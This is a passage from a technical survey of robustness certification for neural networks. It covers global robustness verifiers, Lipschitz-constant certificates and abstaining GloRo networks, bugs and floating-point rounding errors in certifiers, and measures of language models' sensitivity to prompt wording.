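| Particle physics, 80 ReLUs, 16 inputs | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result | proved in 58 s |
| Particle physics | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| Collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 0.001 | 0.6 | no result | proved in 6,914 s |
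| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs, 561 inputs | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, found in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result | proved in 11 s |

The one-sided version of the requirement implies the symmetric one. The activity-recognition network violates the symmetric version at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, so it must also violate the one-sided version at those values, although TwoSafe ran out of memory before it could show this directly.

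The number of ReLUs does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was the easiest, and its proofs needed no splitting. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which is known to make other verification tasks easier. The collision-avoidance network has fewer ReLUs but six layers, and the symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 needed 168,798 splits. That proof also covered only part of the input space, with two of the five inputs ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 and the other three confined to intervals no wider than 0.08.

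The perturbations are also small. The sensor values in the activity-recognition network range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of the range. Noise in a cheap sensor may be larger than that, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover normal use.

### Branch and bound on the differences

SABRE, the verifier from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, checks the limit on score changes. It uses branch and bound, which divides an undecided problem into cases and bounds each case separately. Verifiers for local robustness usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off. SABRE instead splits on which of the two copies has the larger value at a unit's input.

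The running example shows why this can help. With ε = 0.005 and only a range for each difference, we can only show that the score changes by at most 1. Splitting into the cases x′ ≥ x and x′ ≤ x gives a tighter limit. In the first case, both ReLU outputs stay the same or increase, by at most 0.005 each. The score adds 100 times one increase and subtracts 100 times the other, so it changes by at most 0.5. The second case gives the same limit, so one split is enough to get the exact answer.

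In larger networks, the benefit depends on which difference the verifier splits first. SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound and chooses the best one. This estimate takes little time because it reuses quantities from the previous bound.

The evaluation used 817 problems on five networks. RaVeN, an earlier method that bounds differences without splitting, solved 115. SABRE solved 204 of the problems RaVeN did not, while the better of two versions that split on individual ReLUs solved 98 of them. RaVeN and SABRE left almost 500 problems unsolved within the time limits, which ranged from seven minutes to two hours.

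Splitting on differences isn't always better than individual splitting. On the CIFAR-10 network, SABRE solved 23 additional problems, while the best version with individual splits solved 31. The disadvantage came from the smallest perturbations, with ε = 1/256, where SABRE solved 5 and individual splitting solved 16. At ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and individual splitting solved 4. SABRE is also incomplete, because some individual ReLUs may still be approximated too loosely for a proof after it has split on every difference.

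For the image networks, this evaluation checks "global robustness" only within an l∞ ball around one seed image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. Both x and x′ can vary within that ball, so the result is stronger than local robustness at the seed image with the same ε, but it doesn't cover images outside the ball. SABRE handled networks with up to 9,518 neurons on these small regions, so that size isn't comparable to the 500 ReLUs that TwoSafe handled over a full range of sensor values.

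### Noise images

A requirement for all images also covers meaningless noise, which makes up most of the input space. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* acknowledges this but argues that a proof for every image at least includes the meaningful ones, a set that nobody can formally describe.

The reply is correct for proofs, but including noise images can raise the threshold. Suppose some noise image with a margin of 20 can change class, while no photograph with a margin above 5 can. Then δ_min is above 20, and the guarantee leaves out every photograph with a margin between 5 and 20, although all of them are robust. A violation that the verifier finds may also be a noise image, which isn't evidence of a problem in use. Restricting the inputs to the range of a generative model would exclude most of the noise but also, as with a simulator, some real images.

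The objection is weaker for networks with a few physical inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish unconstrained inputs from inputs that must satisfy stated conditions. An engineer can write such conditions for the distance, speed and heading of an aircraft, and a verifier can apply them to both copies of the network.

### Poorly calibrated confidence

The requirements based on margin or confidence assume that a network is less certain near its decision boundaries. If the scores have no jumps, the margin is zero at the boundary, but it may rise very quickly away from it. In the running example, it reaches its maximum only 0.01 from the boundary. In such a network, a high margin is weak evidence that an input is far from the boundary.

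A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Many networks are overconfident. Overconfidence doesn't invalidate a proof, because the verifier works with the scores the network produces. But like any robustness guarantee, the proof doesn't show that a high-confidence answer is correct.

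A fixed confidence threshold is also easy to manipulate. Dividing all scores by 100 leaves the labels unchanged but moves the softmax probabilities closer together. Few or no inputs may then exceed τ = 0.8, which would make the requirement easy to satisfy. With a margin threshold, dividing the scores divides δ_min by the same factor, so the guarantee covers the same inputs as before.

Athavale and colleagues warn that a guarantee is vacuous if no input reaches the required confidence. TwoSafe checks for such inputs at the centres of its zonotopes, and it found them for every network except the collision-avoidance one. A single confident input is weak reassurance because it may not resemble anything the system will receive. An assessor should also report the share of fresh, realistic inputs that exceed the threshold, since the guarantee does not cover the rest.

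### Gaps in the local and global definitions

Izza and Marques-Silva see problems with both kinds of definition and argue that efforts to certify robustness are futile. Margin-based versions address the main gap in each kind, since they cover inputs that nobody has checked and exclude those closest to the boundary.

The argument against certification depends on how one reads a definition from Cohen and colleagues. They call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around that input. Izza and Marques-Silva formalize this with one fixed ε for all inputs, which the blending argument rules out. But the definition allows the size of the set to vary between inputs. In the running example, every input except 0.5 has a radius above zero, although no single ε works for all of them. Randomized smoothing also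 gives each input its own radius, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to its certificates.

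## Lipschitz constants as bounds for all inputs at once

Certifying an input with a known Lipschitz constant takes one ordinary pass through the network, compared with thousands for randomized smoothing. The constant is a number L such that ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖, which limits how fast the scores F can change. It is global if the condition holds for all pairs of inputs, and local if it holds only in some region, such as a ball around one input. A developer can compute a global constant once, after training, and reuse it for every input.

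### From one constant to a radius at every input

Dividing the predicted class's lead by a local constant gives a certified radius, but only up to the edge of the ball where the constant is valid. A global constant works in the same way without that limit. Let Lₖⱼ be a global Lipschitz constant of Fₖ − Fⱼ, the lead of the predicted class k over a rival j. A perturbation δ can reduce this lead by at most Lₖⱼ · ‖δ‖, so the decision holds for every δ with

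‖δ‖ < min over j ≠ k of (Fₖ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Lₖⱼ.

Often a developer knows only one constant L for the whole list of scores, measured in l2. The difference Fₖ − Fⱼ is the scalar product of F with a vector that has +1 in position k, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the difference changes at most √2 · L times as fast as the input. The certified radius is then

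m(x) / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 1, the radius is about 1.41. Adding the constants of the two scores would give 2L and a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues also state the formula for other norms. If both inputs and scores use the l∞ distance, the factor √2 becomes 2.

In the running example, s is already the difference between two scores. Its global constant is 100, the slope between 0.49 and 0.51. The average slope is only 2, because s rises from −1 to 1 over an interval of length 1, and the slope is zero on 98 percent of inputs. At x = 0.2, the global constant gives a certified radius of 1/100 = 0.01, far below the 0.29 from a local constant and the true radius of 0.3. The global constant gives much tighter bounds close to the boundary. The certified radius equals the true radius of 0.005 at x = 0.495, and it is 0.01 at x = 0.489, where the true radius is 0.011.

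The certificate also depends on the score function that the network uses to represent its decisions. The score t(x) = 2(x − 0.5) gives every input the same label as s, but its global Lipschitz constant is 2. At x = 0.2 the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is exact, and the certificate is also exact at every other input. A poor certificate may therefore result from the shape of the score function rather than the location of the decision boundary, and training can change that shape.

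### Computing an upper bound on the constant

The steepest slope of a ReLU network depends on which units can be on at the same time, so the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to find. An upper bound still gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller radius than the exact constant would give.

The simplest bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In the running example, the hidden layer has weights 1 and 1, with norm √2, and the output layer has weights 100 and −100, with norm 100√2. The product is 200, twice the true constant. The hidden layer lengthens vectors most by moving both units together, but the output layer cancels exactly that movement, which the product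 does not account for. In a deep network, such overestimates can accumulate at every layer.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get tighter bounds from a method called LipSDP. It uses the fact that the output of a ReLU always changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. Suppose the input of the running example rises by d, and the outputs of the two ReLUs rise by v₁ and v₂. Both lie between 0 and d, so v₁(d − v₁) and v₂(d − v₂) can't be negative, and adding multiples of them can only increase a bound:

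(change in s)² = 100² · (v₁ − v₂)²

≤ 100² · [ (v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₁(d − v₁) + 2v₂(d − v₂) ]

= 100² · [ d² − (v₁ + v₂ − d)² ]

≤ 100² · d².

The score therefore changes by at most 100d, which gives the exact constant. In a larger network, a solver searches for the multipliers that give the smallest bound by solving a semidefinite program. Using one multiplier per layer instead of one per unit makes the program easier to solve but loosens the bound.

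LipSDP also has a version with multipliers for pairs of units, which Fazlyab and colleagues present as the most accurate. This version is wrong because it assumes that if the inputs of two ReLUs rise by the same amount, their outputs do too. In the running example, the two inputs always rise by the same amount, but between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51 the first output rises by 0.02 while the second stays at zero. Because of the false assumption, the method would give a Lipschitz bound for this example as close to zero as the user likes. Fazlyab and colleagues report that bounds with all the multipliers almost coincide with a simple lower bound, but this error means the agreement is not evidence that the bounds are tight. The versions without pair multipliers remain valid.

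A local bound can use bound propagation. A unit's slope is 1 if it is on throughout the ball and 0 if it is off throughout. An undecided unit can have any slope from 0 to 1. Combining these ranges through the layers gives a range for every derivative. For x = 0.2 and a radius of 0.29, both units are off and the network's slope is zero. For a radius of 0.35, both are undecided and the network's slope could be anything from −100 to 100. The program has to repeat this calculation for every input, and it needs more memory than it would for a global bound because each input in a batch has its own constant.

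### How loose the bounds are

The gradient norm at any input is a lower bound on the global constant, so a search for steep points shows how far an upper bound could be above the true constant. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports such a search for networks trained to have a small constant. The upper bounds are products of layer norms. The last column is the steepest slope found in a small ball around each test image, averaged over the images.

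| Dataset | Upper bound | Largest slope found | Lower as share of upper | Average local slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

The true Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 network lies between 11.0 and 15.8. If it were 11.0, the certified accuracy would be 64 percent instead of 58 percent, so computing the global constant exactly could add at most six percentage points. Local constants might add more, because the slopes near typical images are much smaller than the global maximum. For ordinarily trained networks, the upper bounds are several orders of magnitude larger, so the certificates are useless.

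In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports that the global constant certified 46.1 percent of the test images on a CIFAR-10 network, and that attacks changed the decision on 33.4 percent. The other 20.5 percent were neither certified nor successfully attacked, which Murray takes as a sign that the global bound is loose for that network.

### Networks that abstain

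A GloRo network, the design in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, builds the certificate into the classifier. It adds one more class, "abstain", whose score is

F_abstain(x) = max over i ≠ k of [ Fᵢ(x) + ε · (Kᵢ + Kₖ) ],

where k is the predicted class and Kᵢ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score for class i. This is the highest score any rival could reach, relative to the predicted class, if the input moved by ε in the worst direction. If it is at least as high as Fₖ(x), the network should abstain. A tighter version replaces Kᵢ + Kₖ with the constant of the difference Fₖ − Fᵢ.

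The design comes with two guarantees at different radii:

- If the network answers at x, the original classifier (the one without the extra class) has the same label throughout the ball of radius ε around x.
- If the network answers at both x and x′, and these are within 2ε of each other, it gives them the same label.

The guarantee for pairs follows from the guarantee at a single input. The midpoint between x and x′ is within ε of both, so the original classifier must give it the same label as x and the same label as x′, which means the two labels match. The theorem in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* states the same result with ε as the distance between the two inputs, so a network built with ε/2 satisfies the condition for all pairs within ε of each other.

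In the running example with ε = 0.005, the network answers when the magnitude of its score is above 0.5, so it abstains on inputs between 0.495 and 0.505. Every input that gets an answer is more than 0.005 from the boundary, so two answered inputs with different labels are more than 0.01 apart. An attacker can still make the network abstain by moving the input 0.506 to 0.504.

A loose constant causes too many abstentions. With ε = 0.01, the running example would need a score above 1, which it never reaches, so it would abstain on every input even though 98 percent of inputs have a radius of at least 0.01. With the score t, it would abstain only where the radius is 0.01 or less.

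### Training with the constant

During training, "abstain" is never the correct class, so an ordinary loss function penalizes the network whenever it can't certify its answer. Training can reduce this penalty by increasing the network's margins or by making it less steep. Only the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant matters, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten. Training tends to flatten steep parts that don't help to separate the classes, like the ramp in the running example, because they make the certificates worse everywhere.

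In principle, a global constant can certify every point that local constants can, given a suitable classifier. If local constants certify some classifier at radius ε on a finite set of points, then points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. One can then define a new score as an input's distance to the boundary between the classes' nearest-neighbour regions, with a sign for the class. This score has slope 1 almost everywhere, so its global constant certifies all the same points. Such a function therefore exists, but training may not find it.

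The results on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, about 0.141, suggest that training gets part of the way:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| With local constants (BCP) | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| GloRo, with a global constant | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

The GloRo network certifies more images than BCP, an earlier method, even though BCP uses tighter constants. This suggests that what the network learns during training can matter more than the tightness of the bound. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds with GloRo and 5.8 seconds with BCP. Randomized smoothing certified 64.2 percent of the images but took over ten hours, and each of its certificates has a small chance of being false.

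The GloRo network in the table uses MinMax units instead of ReLUs. A MinMax unit sorts two values, so it never discards part of the signal as a ReLU does when it outputs zero. Multiplying the layer norms means assuming that nothing is lost between layers, so the product suits MinMax units better than ReLUs.

Another approach fixes the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose the limit:

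- A penalty in the loss can push each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, which would make W preserve all lengths. The result is only approximate, so someone still has to bound the actual norms.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into weights of norm at most 1, for example by dividing a matrix by its spectral norm.
- The optimizer can start with length-preserving matrices and choose each update so that they stay length-preserving.

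None of these is enough by itself, because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and tiny margins has tiny certified radii. The loss must therefore also reward margins up to √2 · ε, the margin needed to certify radius ε.

### The limits of piecewise-linear networks

Networks built from ReLU or MinMax units are piecewise linear, meaning their scores consist of flat pieces that meet at edges. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that because of this, Lipschitz certificates for these networks cannot be exact in general, even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly.

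The problem arises at corners of the decision boundary. Suppose that in two dimensions the network assigns class A when both coordinates are negative and class B otherwise. The points of class B at distance exactly ε from class A form two straight lines joined by a quarter circle around the corner. The points that a Lipschitz certificate only just certifies at radius ε all have the same margin. In a piecewise-linear network these points form straight segments, which can't match the quarter circle. If the segments run parallel to the boundary, the certificate fails to cover the whole square of side ε at the corner, although about 21 percent of the square lies outside the quarter circle and is therefore more than ε from class A.

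The loss grows quickly with the dimension. With ten coordinates instead of two, less than 0.3 percent of the corresponding cube lies within ε of the corner, so more than 99.7 percent of its points are robust but have no certificate. The furthest point in a d-dimensional cube is √d · ε from the corner, or 28ε for 784 dimensions, so points that are far more robust than required can lack a certificate. These figures assume right-angled corners and a network that doesn't devote extra units to them. The calculation doesn't show how often real decision boundaries have such corners near data.

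Extra units can approximate the curve with many short segments, so the limit depends partly on network size. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with constant 1 and shortcut connections between layers can approximate any single score function with constant 1 on a bounded region as closely as desired. But the units that round off corners for the certificate don't improve the decisions. Leino also proves that if score functions don't have to be made of flat pieces, every decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce has some score function with exact certificates. He suggests trying smooth activation functions.

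### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Leino (2023) put the best deterministic certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60 percent. By 2025 it had risen to 78.1 percent at ε = 0.141, according to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of the same images correctly.

Part of the progress comes from more data. Brau and colleagues report that artificially generated training images have added as much as eight percentage points, and that in one study each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent, so each further gain requires more new data than the last. Better loss functions have helped too. BRONet, a 2025 design, reduces the reward for margins already well above the target, so training concentrates on the other images. LipNeXt, from 2026, scales to billions of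 parameters and uses an optimizer that keeps its matrices length-preserving.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder to certify this way. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows, and no global Lipschitz constant exists. Researchers have designed substitute attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

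The radius is also small. An l2 change of 0.141 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.0025 each, which is less than one step. A certified accuracy of 78 percent at this radius is therefore little evidence of robustness to the l∞ changes of 8/255 used in many attack benchmarks.

### Errors in the certifier

All these certificates rely on a program that computes the constant correctly. Tobler and colleagues examined the published GloRo code and found errors that an attacker could exploit.

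One bug affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45 percent accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's sensitivity stayed essentially the same, but the code computed constants that were far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at ε = 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the test images it had certified. An assessor could have suspected the score was wrong, since a GloRo network trained for this radius reached only 62.8 percent.

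The code also certified, at every ε, any input that gave all classes equal scores, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. When the weights were extremely small, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero.

Even without bugs, power iteration, the usual method for computing spectral norms, can underestimate them. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as the norm of the matrix M. This ratio can't exceed the true norm, so if the method stops early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius too large. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* recommends running it to convergence after training, which normally makes the error tiny but gives no guarantee. The method can also converge to the wrong value if the starting vector is at right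 angles to the direction that M lengthens most.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of the original, and repeats this n times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking n further square roots. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true norm is 2 and the two methods give:

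| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early costs some certificates but never creates a false one.

Tobler and colleagues used it in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't affect its own results. The proof covers both the computation of the constants and the comparison with the margin, but assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

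Despite the extra safety, the verified certifier certifies almost as many images as the GloRo code. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images at ε = 0.3, and the GloRo code certified 95.76 percent. Attacks showed that the share of images that are actually robust was at most 1.72 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier's certified accuracy was 35.95 percent, 0.22 points below that of the GloRo code on the same network. This is far below the record of 78.1 percent, mainly because of the network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified only 57.7 percent of the images correctly.

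### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier still assumes that the network calculates with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so every operation may round its result. Murray shows that the looseness of a global constant does not always leave enough room for these small errors.

For three networks with ordinary weights, he found pairs of inputs that contradict the verified certifier's certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found no contradictions when he searched around certified test images at the usual radii. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter at radii of practical interest for a network trained without interference, although the certificate doesn't prove this.

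Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates. Murray added one million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the resulting change at the output. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes finer detail from the layer's outputs. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed others.

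A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the network as it actually runs has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. He certifies an input only if, for every rival j,

computed lead − Lₖⱼ · ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

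E_centre bounds the rounding error at x, and E_ball bounds it at every other input within ε of x. The certifier also checks that the calculation cannot overflow. A local Lipschitz constant would work in the same formula, as long as it is valid on the whole ball.

This check rejected every false certificate he had found and certified nothing on the manipulated networks at the usual radii. The table shows the check's drawbacks on unmanipulated networks. EMNIST is a larger set of handwritten characters, here with 62 classes.

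| Network | ε | Certified accuracy, real arithmetic | With rounding allowance | With measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The last column uses a second run of the network with 64-bit numbers to measure the rounding at x and replace some of the worst-case limits. This recovers more than half of the loss on CIFAR-10.

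The EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same hidden layers, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while the allowance for perturbations grows with ε. The input vector's length is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST, so rounding takes up a much larger part of the margin on CIFAR-10.

Murray also adapted Gram iteration to 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on its error. This cut the time needed to calculate the norms for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to about 20 seconds, after which each image took a few milliseconds. With 16-bit numbers, the allowance for rounding error was so large that the method certified nothing. A proof assistant has checked the theorems behind the method but not the Python program that applies them, so the program could still contain bugs like those in the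 GloRo code.

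## Text inputs and language models

Unlike an image, a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest edit replaces, adds or removes one character or word, and it may preserve the meaning or reverse it, as adding "not" does. Gradients and Lipschitz constants apply to the numerical vectors that a language model converts text into, but not to the text itself. For discrete inputs, the basic measure of sensitivity is the number of single changes that alter the output.

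### Sensitivity of functions of bits

Let x be a string of n bits and x⁽ⁱ⁾ the same string with bit i flipped. For a function f with two possible outputs, the sensitivity at x is

s(x) = number of positions i with f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x).

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(x) over all 2ⁿ strings, and the maximum sensitivity is the largest value of s(x). If distance is the number of flipped bits, s(x) = 0 means the same as R(x, 1). Four functions of 10 bits show how far these values can differ:

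| Function | At the all-zero input | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OR (is there at least one 1?) | 10 | 20/1024 ≈ 0.02 | 10 |
| Majority (are there more than five ones?) | 0 | 2520/1024 ≈ 2.46 | 6 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The parity of 10 bits has sensitivity 10 at every input, because flipping any bit changes it. OR also has sensitivity 10 at the all-zero input. At each of the ten inputs with a single 1, only flipping that 1 changes the output, so the sensitivity is 1. It is zero at all other inputs, so the sensitivities sum to 20 over 1,024 inputs, an average of about 0.02.

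Dividing the average by n gives the probability that a random flip in a random input changes the output. For OR this is about 0.2 percent, so a test on random inputs would rarely find a change, even though every flip changes the output at the all-zeros input. The count also does not include changes that require several flips at once. OR has sensitivity zero at an input with exactly two ones, but flipping both of them changes the output.

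### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

Transformers can represent parity, but they are hard to train to compute it, and solutions for short strings fail on longer ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through sensitivity. Attention averages over all positions, so one bit among n usually has little influence. Layer normalization, a step that rescales the values at each position, can amplify the small difference again. Hahn and Rofin write Blowup(x) for a bound on the total amplification at input x and prove that

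s(x) / (C · √(n log n)) ≤ Blowup(x)² + the average of Blowup(x⁽ⁱ⁾)² over all i,

where C depends on the size of the weights. The amplification must therefore be large at a sensitive input or at some of its neighbours, unless the weights are large. Averaged over all inputs, the bound requires C times the mean squared amplification to be at least about √(n / log n) for parity. That is 4.7 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000, so a transformer with fixed weights needs more and more amplification as the strings get longer.

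The bound for individual inputs holds for all but at most a fraction H/n² of bitstrings of length n, where H is the number of attention heads (the units that compute the averages) in a layer. With 8 heads and 100 bits, at most 0.08 percent of strings are exceptions, but that could still be about 10²⁷ strings. The theorem doesn't identify the exceptions, so it doesn't guarantee the bound for any particular input. The inputs people write are such a small share of all strings that every one of them could be an exception.

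The bound for individual inputs can still require amplification when the averaged bound does not. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like √n, which is too slow for the averaged bound to require any. But when a string has almost equal numbers of ones and zeros, flipping any one of about n/2 bits changes the majority. (Hahn and Rofin give this number as n, but only flips in one direction matter.) For most of these strings, the amplification there or at neighbouring strings must grow like the fourth root of n.

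A second theorem shows that if the average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the outputs substantially once the inputs are long enough. For parity with outputs of +1 and −1, the mean squared change in a wide network is at least about 1, which is the change that would result if every output became zero. Training must therefore find a very narrow region of weights. This difficulty disappears if the model can output intermediate results, because it can then update a running parity one bit at a time.

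These theorems explain a preference for functions with low average sensitivity, but they don't show that a language model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question. The averages are over random bits, and rewording a question usually changes many words at once.

### Same accuracy, different answers

For prompts, the perturbation set is a collection of wordings or formats that someone has judged to have the same meaning. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each in two wordings. It gets 60 right in both, 20 only in wording A and 20 only in wording B. Its accuracy is 80 percent with each wording, although 40 answers switch between right and wrong.

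| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy between the wordings | 0 points |
| Questions whose answer switches between right and wrong | 40% |
| Correct answers in wording A that become wrong in wording B | 25% |
| Questions answered correctly in both wordings | 60% |
| Questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 100% |

The difference in accuracy is a score for the whole dataset, while the other measures compare answers question by question. As with the robust accuracy of image classifiers, an average can hide the results on individual inputs.

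*FormatSpread*, by Sclar and colleagues, is a dataset-level method that measures the gap between the best and worst accuracy over a set of prompt formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. It also describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues with 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Someone who compares models using a single prompt for each task may therefore choose the wrong one.

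Instance-level scores compare the responses to different wordings of the same question:

- PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), is the average discrepancy between a model's responses to variants of the same prompt. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average difference in the example is 0.4.
- POSIX, by Chatterjee and colleagues, measures how much the probability of a given response changes when another wording replaces the original prompt. It can detect a change in the model's probabilities even when the answer stays the same.
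- Errica and colleagues use two scores. Sensitivity measures how much the predictions for one input vary across wordings, and consistency measures how similar the predictions are for inputs of the same class. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes how developers can use them to find hard inputs and problematic classes.

The worst wording can also differ from question to question. In the example, each wording scores 80 percent, but taking the worse result for each question gives 60 percent. RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, measures performance under the worst prompts. On this benchmark, the worst result for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, was 9.38 percent, 45.48 points below its best. The 70B model did better on average than the 7B version, but its standard deviation across prompts was slightly larger (0.156 compared with 0.133). *Stability-Aware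 Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) reports a similar finding from *ProSA*, that larger models are not uniformly more robust.

Language models still answer paraphrased questions inconsistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some phrasings and incorrectly in others reached more than 23 percent. Models also often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't use it reliably.

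Some answers may switch between correct and incorrect for reasons other than wording. If a model answers every question correctly with probability 0.8, independently on each run, 32 percent of its answers will switch between two runs of the same prompt. An assessor who samples answers at random should therefore repeat the original prompt as a baseline.

Repeating the same prompt does not show whether a model is sensitive to wording, however. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models picked 20 genes from the same data table under two similar prompts. For some models, the two lists had almost no genes in common, even though each prompt gave stable results when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference between the lists may have been a reasonable response to the instructions. The same doubt applies to any test that uses paraphrases without checking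 that they have the same meaning.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains a model's sensitivity to prompt wording with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in output as the gradient multiplied by the change in input. Like the gradient measures for images, the approximation is reliable only for small changes, so the two wordings being compared must be close together in the model's internal representation.

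### From certified prompts to a population

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) combines certificates for individual prompts into a guarantee for a whole population of prompts. It uses classification tasks in which the first generated token (a word or part of one) gives the answer. The perturbations are random changes that don't affect the meaning, such as format changes and typing errors.

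For a prompt with correct answer y, let ρ be the distance from the model's final internal vector to the nearest boundary with another answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A random alteration shifts ρ by a random amount with mean μ and variance ν. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity lies far from its mean. It implies that the answer is correct for at least a share 1 − φ of the alterations if

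ρ > −μ + √(ν/φ).

For example, with a mean shift of μ = −0.5, a standard deviation of 0.4 and φ = 0.1, a prompt needs a ρ of more than 1.76 to be certified. If the mean shift were zero, 1.26 would be enough. A systematic shift towards the boundary can therefore prevent certification even when the spread is small.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the mean and variance for a uniform distribution over a range of shifts instead of the true, unknown distribution, and add a correction for the difference. They assume that the true distribution is not too concentrated in any small part of the range and that only a limited share of it lies outside the range.

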